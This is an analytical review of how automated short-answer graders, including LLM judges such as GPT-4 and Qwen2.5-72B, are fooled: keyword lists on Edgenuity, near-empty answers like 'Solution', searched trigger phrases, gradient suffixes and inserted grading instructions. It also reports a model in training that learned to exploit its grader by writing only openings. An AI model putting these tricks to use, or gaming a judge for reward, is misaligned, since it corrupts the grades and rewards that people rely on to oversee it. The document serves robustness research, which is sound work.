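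All of these answers came from programs or an expert, not from examinees trying to cheat. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues acknowledge that real test takers may behave differently, especially when the result matters. Some simulated strategies are probably too crude, because a stuck medical student is unlikely to write random words. Mixed answers are more realistic, since a student unsure between two diagnoses might write both, perhaps without thinking of it as cheating. Retraining ACTA on simulated answers made it harder to fool. GPT-4, tested on the same strategies, had different weaknesses.

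### Earlier tests on competition graders

Higgins and Heilman simulated such strategies before BERT existed. In *Managing What We Can Measure* (2014), they argued that before states use a scoring program, they should measure how easily students can game it. They demonstrated this on open-source short-answer graders from the competition that produced ASAP-SAS. The simulated strategies were repeating an answer, adding words from the question and adding general academic words.

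Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019) describe what is probably the same experiment in more detail in *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines*, a patent held by the testing company Educational Testing Service. They tried these three strategies on three graders and ten questions. The patent, filed in 2014, doesn't name the dataset, but ASAP-SAS also has ten questions.

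They measured a strategy by its average effect on the score:

Γ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Score(s(Rᵢ)) − Score(Rᵢ) ]

Here Rᵢ is the i-th of N real answers, s(Rᵢ) is the same answer after the strategy has changed it, and Γ is the average gain in points. The formula subtracts each answer's original score, which many later studies didn't do.

One study tested 54 combinations of three changes to each answer: repeating it zero, one or two extra times; adding 0, 15 or 30 words from the question; and adding one of six amounts of academic words, from 0 to 30. One combination left the answer unchanged. For each grader and question, the study reported the combination with the largest gain. On four of the ten questions, this combination raised the average score from one grader, labelled JZ, by more than a point. If these were ASAP-SAS questions, which have a maximum of two or three points, that is at least a third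 of the marks.

A student wouldn't know which of the 53 changes worked best on a given question, so these gains are higher than a student could expect, and the effects of single strategies are a better guide. Repeating an answer two extra times raised JZ's scores by an average of 0.18 points across the questions, and the other two graders were less susceptible. Adding random words from the question raised scores from all three graders, JZ's the most.

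The average gain doesn't show whether wrong answers passed, because the experiment changed right and wrong answers alike. An answer with full marks can't gain anything, so if half of the answers had full marks and the other half gained two points each, the average gain would be one point. Partly correct answers could also have gained a little while worthless ones still got zero. The patent's results therefore can't be converted into a false acceptance rate.

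### Keyword lists on Edgenuity

The best-documented case of students fooling a short-answer grader in real coursework involves much simpler software. In September 2020, when Los Angeles schools were fully online, a 12-year-old got 50% on his first history assignment on the learning platform Edgenuity. According to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, the grade arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers. His mother, the historian Dana Simmons, concluded that a program had graded them.

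Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020) quotes The Verge's report on how Simmons's son got perfect scores from Edgenuity. The software showed the correct answers at the end of each assignment. Simmons compared them with her son's work and guessed that the program was checking for keywords. From then on he wrote two long sentences followed by a list of relevant words, usually taken from the article or video behind the question.

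Edgenuity's website confirmed the guess. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes the company's rule that, on questions that use keywords, an answer gets 100% if it contains at least one keyword and 0% if it contains none. On other questions, the percentage depended on how many keywords the answer contained.

Listing words is a good strategy under the first rule because only one word has to match, the student doesn't need to know which one, and, according to the website, irrelevant words don't lower the score. If each word had an independent 20% chance of being a keyword, a list of seven would earn full marks 79% of the time (1 − 0.8^7).

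Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020), a post on an education blog, reproduces one of the boy's answers from a public radio report. The question was how Constantinople's location helped it grow wealthy. He wrote two sentences saying that the city lay between two seas and between Europe and Asia Minor, which made it a hub for trade. He then added the list "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa".

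A human grader would probably have given those two sentences most or all of the marks without the list. The answer isn't wrong, so it isn't adversarial by the definition used for the attacks on other graders. The boy had started using lists after getting half marks for an ordinary attempt, and the list mainly protected him against the risk that the grader would mark a good answer too low. But his mother said that he had gone from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing".

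Other students' methods fit the definition better because their answers made no attempt to address the question. Two students at different high schools told The Verge that they often pasted the question into the answer box, since it was likely to contain keywords. One had done this for a whole semester and received full credit "pretty much every time". Another student had submitted batches of related words only when he was "completely clueless", and said this worked more often than not.

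These success rates are much higher than the 6.1% for words from the question on ACTA. The Edgenuity figures are students' recollections, and the questions were different, but the design of the graders probably explains most of the gap. Edgenuity's program only checked whether certain words were present, while ACTA compares whole answers. The Edgenuity case is therefore weak evidence of how well copying works on graders that use BERT or a newer language model.

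The Edgenuity case shows how human review can fail in practice. The company told a radio reporter that its scores were meant to guide teachers, not replace them, and that teachers could override any grade. Students told The Verge that this rarely seemed to happen. One said that if teachers were reading the answers, "they didn't care". A question pasted in as an answer is obvious to anyone who reads it, so one student's full credit for a semester suggests that nobody read that student's answers or nobody acted on them.

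More than 20,000 schools used Edgenuity at the time, including schools in 20 of the country's 25 largest districts. Many students could therefore have cheated in this way, but the figure does not show how many did. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* notes that short-answer questions were only a small part of the work, which limited the stakes.

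Imagine Learning, the company behind Edgenuity, has since added a language-model tool to EdgeEX, which it calls the next generation of the platform. It announced the tool as a grading assistant for writing (Imagine Learning, 2024). In a 2025 case study, the company reported that 58% of feedback on short writing came from the tool by spring 2025, and described teachers as choosing from its suggested comments. If the teacher reads the answer before accepting a suggestion, a student would have to fool the teacher as well as the software.

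### Other evidence of real attempts

Outside Edgenuity, few sources document students trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the closest examples come from other kinds of test. *Test-takers have a say* (2023) reports interviews with people who had taken language tests, some scored by AI and some by humans. Several described memorizing templates and filling the gaps with words that suited the question. In AI-scored speaking tests, some repeated what they had said or kept talking without correcting themselves, hoping to mislead the scoring program.

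The test takers interviewed had learned these methods from language schools, other test takers and websites, so a trick that worked could spread quickly. But the interviews don't show whether the methods raised scores. Some interviewees didn't know how the scoring worked, so they may have been repeating themselves for no benefit.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues trained a program to recognise when students using learning software were gaming the system in their written answers to open-ended questions. Gaming meant trying to get through the material by exploiting the software. Given one gamed answer and one ordinary answer, the program would rate the gamed one as more suspicious about 82% of the time. This supports the view that students do write such answers when a computer is their only reader, but an answer can count as gaming without earning any credit.

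The press reports on Edgenuity, by contrast, describe attempts that earned credit, but they quote only a handful of students, and a reporter looking for people who beat the program is unlikely to hear from those who tried and failed. Neither kind of evidence shows what share of accepted answers in real coursework are attempts to cheat. A platform could estimate this by having teachers regrade a random sample of accepted answers, but none appears to have published an estimate.

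## Tests on large language models used as graders

Some earlier graders learned from scored answers that long answers tend to get good marks. A prompted large language model isn't trained on scored answers, so it can't learn this from them. In tests from 2025 and 2026, repeating an answer, padding it or listing several answers mostly failed on prompted models. But some models accepted a single word or punctuation mark as a correct answer, apparently because they filled in the rest. Most of the tests used models released between 2023 and 2025, which are at least a generation older than the best models of late 2026.

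### GPT-4 on the medical strategies

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues tested their three simulated strategies on GPT-4, with 100 answers per strategy, as well as on ACTA, the similarity-based medical grader. GPT-4 accepted 11% of the answers made of random words from the patient description, 3% of the case summaries and 1% of the answers that mixed right and wrong diagnoses. ACTA had accepted 6.1%, 18.9% and 43.5% respectively, so the ranking of the strategies was reversed. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is two generations behind OpenAI's models of late 2026.

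The most likely reason is that the two graders had different information. ACTA compares an answer with scored answers, and a mixed answer contains the text of a correct one. GPT-4's prompt contained only the question and the student's answer, so the model had to work out the diagnosis itself. It could also detect that the student had named two diseases when the question asked for one.

Random words fail on ACTA because they resemble no correct answer, but GPT-4 sometimes accepted them. Its written explanations show that when the words gave no clue to the disease, it diagnosed the patient from the question and then credited the student with the diagnosis. It made a similar mistake with some summaries. For example, it accepted one that listed a patient's sleepiness, weight gain and high blood pressure because these symptoms pointed to the right answer, a sleep study.

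The researchers also tried two prompts that included examples of correct answers. Results from these prompts would have shown whether GPT-4 behaves more like ACTA when it has correct answers to compare with, but the study reports figures only for the prompt without examples, which performed best overall. The error analysis discusses more than one accepted mixed answer, although GPT-4 accepted only one in 100 with the reported prompt, so some of the accepted answers it discusses probably came from the prompts with examples.

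GPT-4's false acceptance rate was 6% on real answers, compared with 11% for random words and 3% and 1% for the other two strategies. The 6% is based on too few answers to show that copying random words worked better than an ordinary wrong answer. The study reports 93% accuracy and 97% precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) on 100 real answers. The only whole numbers that fit all three figures are 2 acceptances among about 33 wrong answers and 5 rejections among about 67 right ones. With 2 out of 33, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 20%. The difference between 11% for random words and 1% for mixed answers is too large to be a likely result of chance, but the difference between 3% and 1% is not.

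### Padding, contradictions and off-topic answers

In March 2026, Walsh and Ivan tested a scorer that runs on GPT-5 models, which are newer than GPT-4 but a generation old by late 2026. Besides repeating answers, they padded them with text that either named the skill the question was meant to assess or rephrased the scenario in the question. Neither kind of padding raised scores. Answers to a different question lost many points and often got the lowest possible score.

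Rephrasing the scenario is close to what students did on Edgenuity when they pasted in the question. However, Walsh and Ivan added the rephrased text to real answers, so their result doesn't show how the scorer would grade the question alone.

*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) tested models that compare a free-text answer with a reference answer. The three manipulations were adding length without content, giving several vague answers, and giving the correct answer and then contradicting it. They didn't raise scores and often lowered them. Models that had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" resisted the manipulations better than models that could give partial credit. This suggests that a language model doesn't accept lists, as ACTA often did, just because it has a reference answer.

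### Near-empty answers

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, several kinds of fixed text to grade. Some were non-answers such as "solution", some were written to persuade the grader, for example by praising their own quality, and others imitated the format of a grade. The prompt contained the question, the reference answer and the five SciEntsBank labels. The model rejected over 90% of the texts in every group.

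The paper's text gives 1,000 answers per group, but a figure gives 500. The reported percentages fit 500 better because they are all multiples of 0.2, and one answer in 500 is 0.2%. With 1,000 answers, some percentages would probably have an odd digit after the decimal point.

If the sample was 500, the model labelled the one-word answer "solution" correct 23 times (4.6%) and partially correct 25 times (5%). One of these cases was a question about cups A and B, which contained chemical solutions. The model wrote that the student had correctly explained why the masses would be equal.

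The prompt's numbering may have caused some of the other errors, because 0 stood for correct and 3 for irrelevant. A model that wrote "0" to give zero marks would have marked the answer correct. The explanation about the cups rules out this confusion in that case, but the paper doesn't examine all 23.

The model sometimes gave partial credit to the self-praising answer even when its written feedback identified the problem. In one case, it wrote that the answer did not describe the function of a seed coat and only commented on the quality of an ideal answer, but still labelled it partially correct. The paper reports a 95.2% rejection rate and a 3.2% failure rate for this text, which leaves 1.6% unaccounted for.

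It is also unclear how much the fixed texts raised the model's usual error rate. On real answers, the model agreed with the human label only 57% of the time under the five-label scheme, and it often labelled irrelevant answers partially correct. The paper doesn't give a rate for that mistake, so "solution" may have passed no more often than a real pupil's irrelevant answer.

#### Much higher rates in another study

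Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found far worse results with the same model. They came across the problem by accident while using Qwen2.5-72B to grade the answers of a second model, which was being trained on those grades. The second model stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution", because the grader accepted them. It had in effect found an exploit by submitting answers many times, as a student on a learning platform might.

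The researchers then tested ten near-empty answers on a range of models. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each model received a question, one of these answers and the reference answer, and replied only YES or NO. The table gives the average acceptance rate across the ten answers on each dataset, and the highest rate for any one answer on any dataset.

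| Model | Questions from many subjects | General reasoning | School arithmetic | Competition maths | Olympiad-level maths | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
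| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |

All six models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The first column is closest to short-answer grading because it covers factual and commonsense questions. On these, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the attacks less than 1% of the time on average, but GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" 28.9% of the time. By the formula used for the trigger phrases, a student who wrote this whenever they didn't know the answer could expect a score of 50% while knowing only 30% of the answers with GPT-4o as the grader, and none of them with Qwen2.5-72B.

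Close agreement with human graders did not mean that a model would reject near-empty answers. On real answers, Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B. Yet the 72B model accepted 66.8% of the near-empty answers overall, and the 7B model accepted 12.6%. Across seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the acceptance rate was lowest for the smallest model, which was almost useless as a grader. The rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

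#### Why the two studies differ

Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" 69.2% of the time on the questions from many subjects, compared with 4.6% (9.6% with partial credit) for "solution" on SciEntsBank. Both the questions and the prompts differed. In their prompt, Zhao and colleagues introduced the answer as a "solution process" and asked whether its final answer matched the reference, so "Solution" could look like a heading with the working still to come. The SciEntsBank prompt described the text as a student answer, included "irrelevant" as a label and required a short justification. No one has tested these differences separately.

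Zhao and colleagues tested removing the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on the questions from many subjects and from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic. This suggests that the model had been solving the question itself, finding that its solution matched the reference, and crediting the student. GPT-4 appears to have done the same with random words from the patient description. But Qwen's rate on general reasoning fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the whole explanation. Removing the question is also impractical when the answer makes no sense without it.

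Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote of five gradings was unreliable. It lowered the overall rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The wording of a prompt can also make ordinary grading much less accurate. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, used 171 combinations of models and settings to grade a practical computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The best combination had an average error of 1.64 points out of 35, while the two people who graded each exam differed by an average of 2.61. But when the researchers added a short introduction telling the model to grade strictly, the average error of 14 of the 17 open-weight models rose to 8 points or more. Three of them stopped grading altogether. The cause was two sentences about withholding credit, including "never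 give partial credit". A teacher who demands strictness to block empty answers could therefore do more harm than the cheating would.

#### What has been fixed

Zhao and colleagues nearly eliminated the problem in their own models by training Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded responses and 20,000 opening sentences from worked solutions, with the openings labelled as wrong. The openings did not include any of the ten test answers. The overall acceptance rate fell from 12.6% to 0.1%, and kappa with human graders rose from 0.80 to 0.90.

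Most of this improvement came from training on the 160,000 graded responses. Another version of the same model, trained only on those responses, accepted 1.1% on average. The added openings helped mainly with the worst cases, lowering the highest rate for any one answer from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025) report in *AdvJudge-Zero* that general-purpose open-weight models still have the weakness. They also found that contentless text usually worked much less often when added to a real wrong answer than when used alone, and that retraining helped. Nobody appears to have published the same test on the leading proprietary models of late 2026. o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had encouragingly low rates on the questions from many subjects, but both did much worse on some of the maths questions.

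### Phrases and words found by searching

Universal phrases can also raise the scores that language models give. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, used FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model, to find such phrases, then tested them on Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. All four models are several generations old by late 2026. They rated summaries and dialogue replies for qualities such as consistency, without a reference answer.

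The search doesn't use gradients. It tries every word in an English word list at the end of the sample texts, keeps the one that raises the average score most, and repeats this for the next word. To detect small improvements, it uses the expected score:

ŝ = Σₖ k · P(k)

Here P(k) is the probability the model gives to a score of k. If a word lowers the probability of a 3 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises the probability of a 4 from 0.1 to 0.4, the most likely score is still 3, but the expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.4. The search can then build on that gain.

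On FlanT5-xl, a four-word phrase raised the average overall score for summaries from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5, and for dialogue replies from 2.93 to 4.63. When phrases were transferred to other models, those that targeted the continuity of dialogue worked on nearly all of them, while those for summaries had mixed success. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases, possibly because the longer ones fitted FlanT5-xl too closely.

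These results show that universal phrases can work on prompted models, but not that they work on short-answer graders. A fixed phrase may raise a model's rating of a summary's fluency or consistency, but it can't supply a fact that is in the reference answer and missing from the student's.

Raina and colleagues also tried to detect the phrases by using another language model to measure how unnatural each text was. The filter worked less well than their reported scores suggest. Half of their test texts contained a phrase. Given that proportion, the reported precision and the share of altered texts caught imply that the filter also flagged between 23% and 85% of the unaltered texts, depending on the phrase, so an honest student's answer would have a good chance of being flagged.

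#### Searched suffixes on short answers

*GradingAttack*, published in February 2026, applied a gradient search to short-answer grading. It tested seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024 and much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The search added 20 tokens to the end of a grading prompt and changed them for up to 500 rounds to raise the probability of the attacker's chosen grade. Of the five datasets, only SciEntsBank supplied real student answers. The other four were all in mathematics, and 42 language models wrote the answers for them.

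On SciEntsBank, the success rate averaged 15%:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.7% |
| InternLM2.5-7B-Chat | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 23.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 25.6% |

A student would probably do worse than this, because the search needs the model's gradients and produces a separate string for each grading prompt, leaving no phrase to memorise. The string also goes after the entire prompt, where a student usually can't write. When the researchers moved a different attack text from the end of the prompt to the end of the student's answer, its success rate on one of the maths datasets fell from 49% to 30%.

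The third reason is that the success rate counts every grade that matches the attacker's target, not just wrong answers that newly pass. On one set of maths problems, the reported success rate was over 35%, but only a little over 15% of answers changed from incorrect to correct. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for SciEntsBank in its text, so readers can't separate the 15% average success rate there from the base error rate.

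*GradingAttack* also ranks attacks by a "camouflage" score, which is highest when the grader's overall accuracy hardly changes. A suffix that succeeded 4.8% of the time scored 0.70, while another attack that succeeded 99.9% of the time scored 0.64. An attack can keep accuracy steady by making the grader reject some right answers while accepting wrong ones. That might suit someone who wants to corrupt a whole class's grades unnoticed, but not a student who wants a better mark.

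Another kind of attack puts instructions or fake grading examples in the answer. In a June 2026 study by Li, Filippov and colleagues, *Important You should give me full credits!*, these attacks raised scores in an average of 56.9% of attempts on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models.

#### Changes to single words

The suffixes in *GradingAttack* don't change the words of the answer, so they provide little evidence about the attack that inserts adjectives and adverbs. The closest test to that attack is in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, which changed SciEntsBank answers at random before Qwen 2.5-72B graded them. Adding unimportant words made the grades somewhat less accurate, and replacing words with supposed synonyms reduced accuracy the most. Paraphrasing whole answers made almost no difference.

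Grades can become less accurate without wrong answers passing. In both errors that the paper examines in detail, the model rejected a right answer after the program changed its wording. In one, a pupil had written "The motor will go on", and the program turned this into "The alarm will go off". The model was right to reject the new version, and the error came from the program's choice of synonyms. In the other, the replacements left a garbled sentence about the hardness of topaz, and the model rejected it for naming quartz, a word that wasn't in the answer.

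Random changes are also a weak substitute for the search that Filighera and colleagues used to find their adjectives and adverbs. Nobody appears to have published such a search on a prompted language model, although it would need only the model's grades and so could be run on proprietary models.

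## Why short answers matched to a reference are exposed

There are six plausible reasons why short-answer graders accept wrong answers. Some would apply to any program that scores text, and others only to short texts or certain designs. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues call similarity-based graders "especially vulnerable", which implies that other graders are less vulnerable. For each reason, the table lists a prediction that an experiment could disprove.

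| Proposed reason | Prediction | Graders it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of misspelling and paraphrase | Graders that tolerate more variation accept more wrong answers | All |
| Shared words count for more than their roles | Reversing or negating a correct answer barely changes its grade | All, especially those that match answers |
| Training answers are sincere | Graders that saw few worthless answers in training accept more of them | Those trained on scored answers |
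| Misleading features | Adding a feature common in correct training answers raises acceptance | Those trained on scored answers |
| Forced choice | Attacks succeed mainly on answers near the pass line | Those that must choose a label |
| Weight of each word | The same added words affect a short answer more than a long one | All |

### Tolerance of misspelling and paraphrase

Ding and colleagues asked whether graders are easy to fool because they must accept misspelled answers such as "Pendas are eating bambboo". They cite an experiment by Horbach and colleagues in which adding up to 50% spelling errors to each answer hardly affected scoring.

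A grader can tolerate misspellings without accepting much nonsense. Only 151 of the roughly 309 million six-letter strings are "bamboo" or differ from it by one letter, so about one random string in two million would qualify. Ding and colleagues' support vector machine tolerated misspellings in a riskier way, by giving credit for short letter sequences wherever they occurred. Removing those sequences made it reject more nonsense, as predicted. But Laarmann-Quante and colleagues used the same kind of letter features, and one of their models rejected at least 99.9% of answers made of random letters. The GPT-5 scorer that Walsh and Ivan tested also tolerated heavy misspelling while giving low scores to nearly random text.

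Paraphrase is harder to handle, because the grader has to accept words that aren't in the reference answer. The best evidence comes from essay scoring. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, tested a BERT-based scorer and two other neural networks. They measured how much each word contributed to an essay's score, then replaced the top and bottom 10% of words with others that had similar vectors. The replacements often changed the meaning, for example by turning "agility" into "cleverness" in a sentence about exercise. The scores changed by only 2.4% to 9.8% on average, depending on the scorer. Two experienced human raters thought the score should have gone down in 78% of cases.

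### Shared words, roles and negation

"The harder mineral scratches the softer one" and "The softer mineral scratches the harder one" contain the same words. A grader that averages one fixed vector per word would compute the same average for both and so give them the same grade. BERT adjusts each word's vector to its position and neighbours, so it can distinguish the two sentences, but training determines whether it does.

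Several results suggest that graders often rely on shared words. The BERT grader that students attacked in Darmstadt accepted "The plant needs no water", and ACTA accepted 43.5% of answers that mixed right and wrong diagnoses. In a 2023 follow-up study, *Similarity-Based Content Scoring - A more Classroom-Suitable Alternative to Instance-Based Scoring?*, Bexte and colleagues tested a very simple grader that copied the score of the training answer the fewest character edits away from the new answer. This grader does not represent roles or negation, yet it was often surprisingly strong on Beetle and SciEntsBank. If overlap in spelling is enough to grade many honest answers, training may do little to make a model learn anything subtler.

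Shuffling the words of correct answers hurt Willms and Padó's Beetle model far more than their SciEntsBank model. A reference-matched grader can therefore learn to use word order when the questions depend on it.

The evidence on negation is weaker. Willms and Padó cite an earlier finding by Ettinger that BERT was insensitive to negation when predicting words. In their own experiment, they deleted every adverb, including "not", from the student answers. RoBERTa's acceptance rate then fell by 1 to 22 percentage points for correct answers, depending on the test set, and changed by no more than 2 points for wrong answers. Since the other adverbs were missing too, this doesn't show how "not" affects the grade. A direct test would add "not" to correct answers, have people confirm that the changed answers are wrong, and count how many the grader still accepts.

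Classifiers trained separately for each question also depend on shared words. Ding and colleagues' support vector machine had no reference answer to match, but shuffled answers were still the hardest type of adversarial answer for it.

Mixed answers may be a particular problem for graders that match whole answers. Suppose the vectors for a right and a wrong diagnosis are equally long and at right angles, and their average represents an answer that gives both. The average has a cosine of 0.71 with the vector for the right diagnosis, so a grader with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the mixed answer.

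### Sincere training answers

Most training answers come from people who were trying to answer the question. A per-question classifier may therefore learn to tell good attempts from bad ones without learning to reject text that isn't an attempt at all. In a linear classifier, the score is

score = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ is 1 if feature j occurs in the answer and 0 otherwise, wⱼ is the weight of that feature, and b is a constant. If an answer contains none of the features, only b remains, and b may be high if most of the training answers earned points. This could be why Laarmann-Quante and colleagues' two faulty models accepted foreign-language text.

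A grader that copies the score of the nearest training answer has a different problem, because some answer is always the nearest, even if it barely resembles the new one. About 13% of the training answers to ASAP-SAS question 2 scored zero. If random text were equally likely to be nearest to any training answer, it would earn points about 87% of the time. Nobody appears to have tested random text on the grader that Bexte and colleagues proposed in 2022.

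ACTA avoids this problem by requiring a minimum similarity, and it accepted only 6.1% of the answers made of random words from the patient description. A threshold is a simple way for a matching grader to reject text that doesn't resemble any reference answer. Matching could therefore be safer than an ordinary classifier against nonsense answers.

Willms and Padó's results show that sincere wrong answers can be enough to teach a model to reject some nonsense. About 60% of the answers in their datasets were incorrect, and after training on these datasets, RoBERTa rejected nearly all short random strings. But it accepted most of the long ones, so its ability to reject nonsense didn't extend to strings of unusual length.

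### Features that predict the label

Ding and colleagues call the letter pair "kg" a "predictive, but non-robust feature". They take the idea from a 2019 paper on image recognition by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature is predictive if it tends to occur with a particular label in ordinary data. It is non-robust if an attacker can break that link without changing the correct label. Correct answers about stretching plastics may contain "kg" more often than incorrect ones, but adding "kg" to a wrong answer doesn't make it right.

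Answer length is another such feature. If this explanation is right, length should affect a grader more when it was a better guide to correctness in the training data. Willms and Padó's figures allow a rough check:

| | Beetle | SciEntsBank |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of correct answers, compared with incorrect ones | 32% longer | 18% longer |
| Extra false acceptances after one repetition | 17 to 20 points | 13 to 16 points |
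| Extra false acceptances after two repetitions | 28 to 31 points | 23 to 27 points |

The figures fit the prediction, although the two datasets also differ in subject, question type and number of reference answers. A better experiment would be to train one grader on the original data and another on a version in which correct and incorrect answers had the same lengths, then repeat the attack on both. The GPT-5 scorer, which wasn't trained on scored answers to its task, gave slightly lower scores to repeated answers, which also fits the prediction.

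Individual words provide more mixed evidence. Some of the adjectives and adverbs that fooled Filighera and colleagues' BERT grader were much more common in correct training answers, but "better" worked even though it was more common in incorrect ones. Singla and colleagues examined trigger words for essay scorers using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w, s) = log [ P(w, s) / (P(w) P(s)) ]

This value is zero if word w and score s are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than by chance. On one essay question, "homesickness" had a value of 1.78 with the top score, and the misspelling "conclution" had 1.33 with a score of zero. However, the researchers write that the most harmful triggers had the lowest values, which contradicts their explanation. They give no values for words that failed as triggers, so the examples don't show that the association made the triggers work.

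### Forced choices

When a grader must label every answer correct or incorrect, a small change in its output can give a wrong answer full marks. Filighera and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because BERT already had low confidence in its labels for most of the wrong answers that it marked correct after a word was inserted.

But a forced choice doesn't necessarily increase the total number of undeserved marks. Suppose the scores of 100 wrong answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the pass line is at 0.5, and an inserted word adds 0.05 to every score. Five answers cross the line and gain a full mark each. If the grader awarded the score itself as partial credit, all 100 answers would gain 0.05, which also adds up to five marks.

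The total therefore depends on how many wrong answers score close to the pass mark. BERT was confident about most of the incorrect answers it rejected, so in its case pass-or-fail grading would give fewer undeserved marks than partial credit would. The language models in *Gaming the Answer Matcher* were also harder to manipulate when they couldn't give partial credit.

Small shifts near a boundary also can't explain the largest failures, such as a grader that gives points to more than 90% of random-letter answers. Essay scorers with many possible scores can change their output a lot too. Singla and colleagues report that adding three words to a 350-word essay could move the predicted score by half the scale.

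### The weight of each word

It seems obvious that one extra word matters more in an answer of 12 words than in an essay of 300. For averaged word vectors, the difference is easy to calculate. If n words have the mean vector m and a student adds a word with vector x, the new mean is

m′ = (nm + x) / (n + 1) = m + (x − m) / (n + 1)

The mean moves by 1/13 of the distance between x and m in the 12-word answer, and by 1/301 in the 300-word essay. The same word therefore has about 23 times as much effect on the short answer. To have the same effect on the essay, the student would have to add 25 copies of the word.

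The same calculation shows why such a grader has difficulty with negation. If the vector for "not" is as long as the mean vector of the other 12 words and at right angles to it, adding "not" produces a new mean whose cosine with the old one is 0.997. Although a word affects the mean more in a short answer than in a long one, its effect can still be too small to change the grade.

#### How transformers differ

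A transformer computes weighted averages, but the weights aren't equal. Its attention mechanism gives each word a score and makes the weight proportional to the exponential of that score. If n words have the same score and an added word's score is higher by g, the added word's weight is

a = e^g / (e^g + n)

| Advantage of the added word (g) | Weight among 12 other words | Weight among 300 other words | Ratio |
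|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | 0.3% | 23 |
| 2 | 38% | 2.4% | 16 |
| 4 | 82% | 15% | 5 |

The more attention a word attracts, the less the length of the text protects against it. An attacker can therefore search for trigger words that attract a lot of attention.

The equal-weight formula leaves out other effects too. Each word's vector depends on the words around it, so adding a word changes all the other vectors. Further layers can then amplify a small change. The Sentence-BERT model in Bexte and colleagues' grader does average its word vectors, but only after these steps. A BERT-type grader takes the reference answer and the student's answer together as one input, so a 12-word answer may be only half of that input.

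*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves a similar result. Exchanging one of a transformer's n input symbols, other than the last, for another changes the output at the last position by at most a constant divided by n. This supports the idea that single words matter less in longer texts. But the constant depends on the model's parameters and may be large, so we can't use the result to determine how much one word can change the output for a text of 12 or even 300 words. The result also covers only exchanging a symbol, whereas a trigger adds several.

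*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) shows that the limit depends on how the model computes attention. On tasks such as recognising strings by their first symbol alone, a standard transformer becomes less confident as the string grows. Multiplying the attention scores by log n fixes this. With natural logarithms, a word with a score of 1 among n words with a score of 0 has a weight of n/(n + n), or one half, at any length.

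#### What experiments show

The essay triggers provide a partial test. Singla and colleagues searched separately for phrases that raised scores and phrases that lowered them. The table shows the percentage of essays on which three-word phrases succeeded. The essay questions come from ASAP-AES, the essay-scoring counterpart of ASAP-SAS. The memory network compares essays with stored examples of each grade, and SkipFlow tracks how closely the parts of an essay are related.

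| Question | Average words | Score range | SkipFlow: raised / lowered | BERT: raised / lowered | Memory network: raised / lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | 0–3 | 100 / 14 | 89 / 31 | 89 / 15 |
| 6 | 150 | 0–4 | 86 / 40 | 66 / 27 | 86 / 40 |
| 7 | 250 | 0–30 | 56 / 81 | 55 / 77 | 60 / 80 |
| 1 | 350 | 2–12 | 68 / 43 | 71 / 53 | 67 / 38 |
| 8 | 650 | 0–60 | 43 / 75 | 46 / 61 | 41 / 70 |

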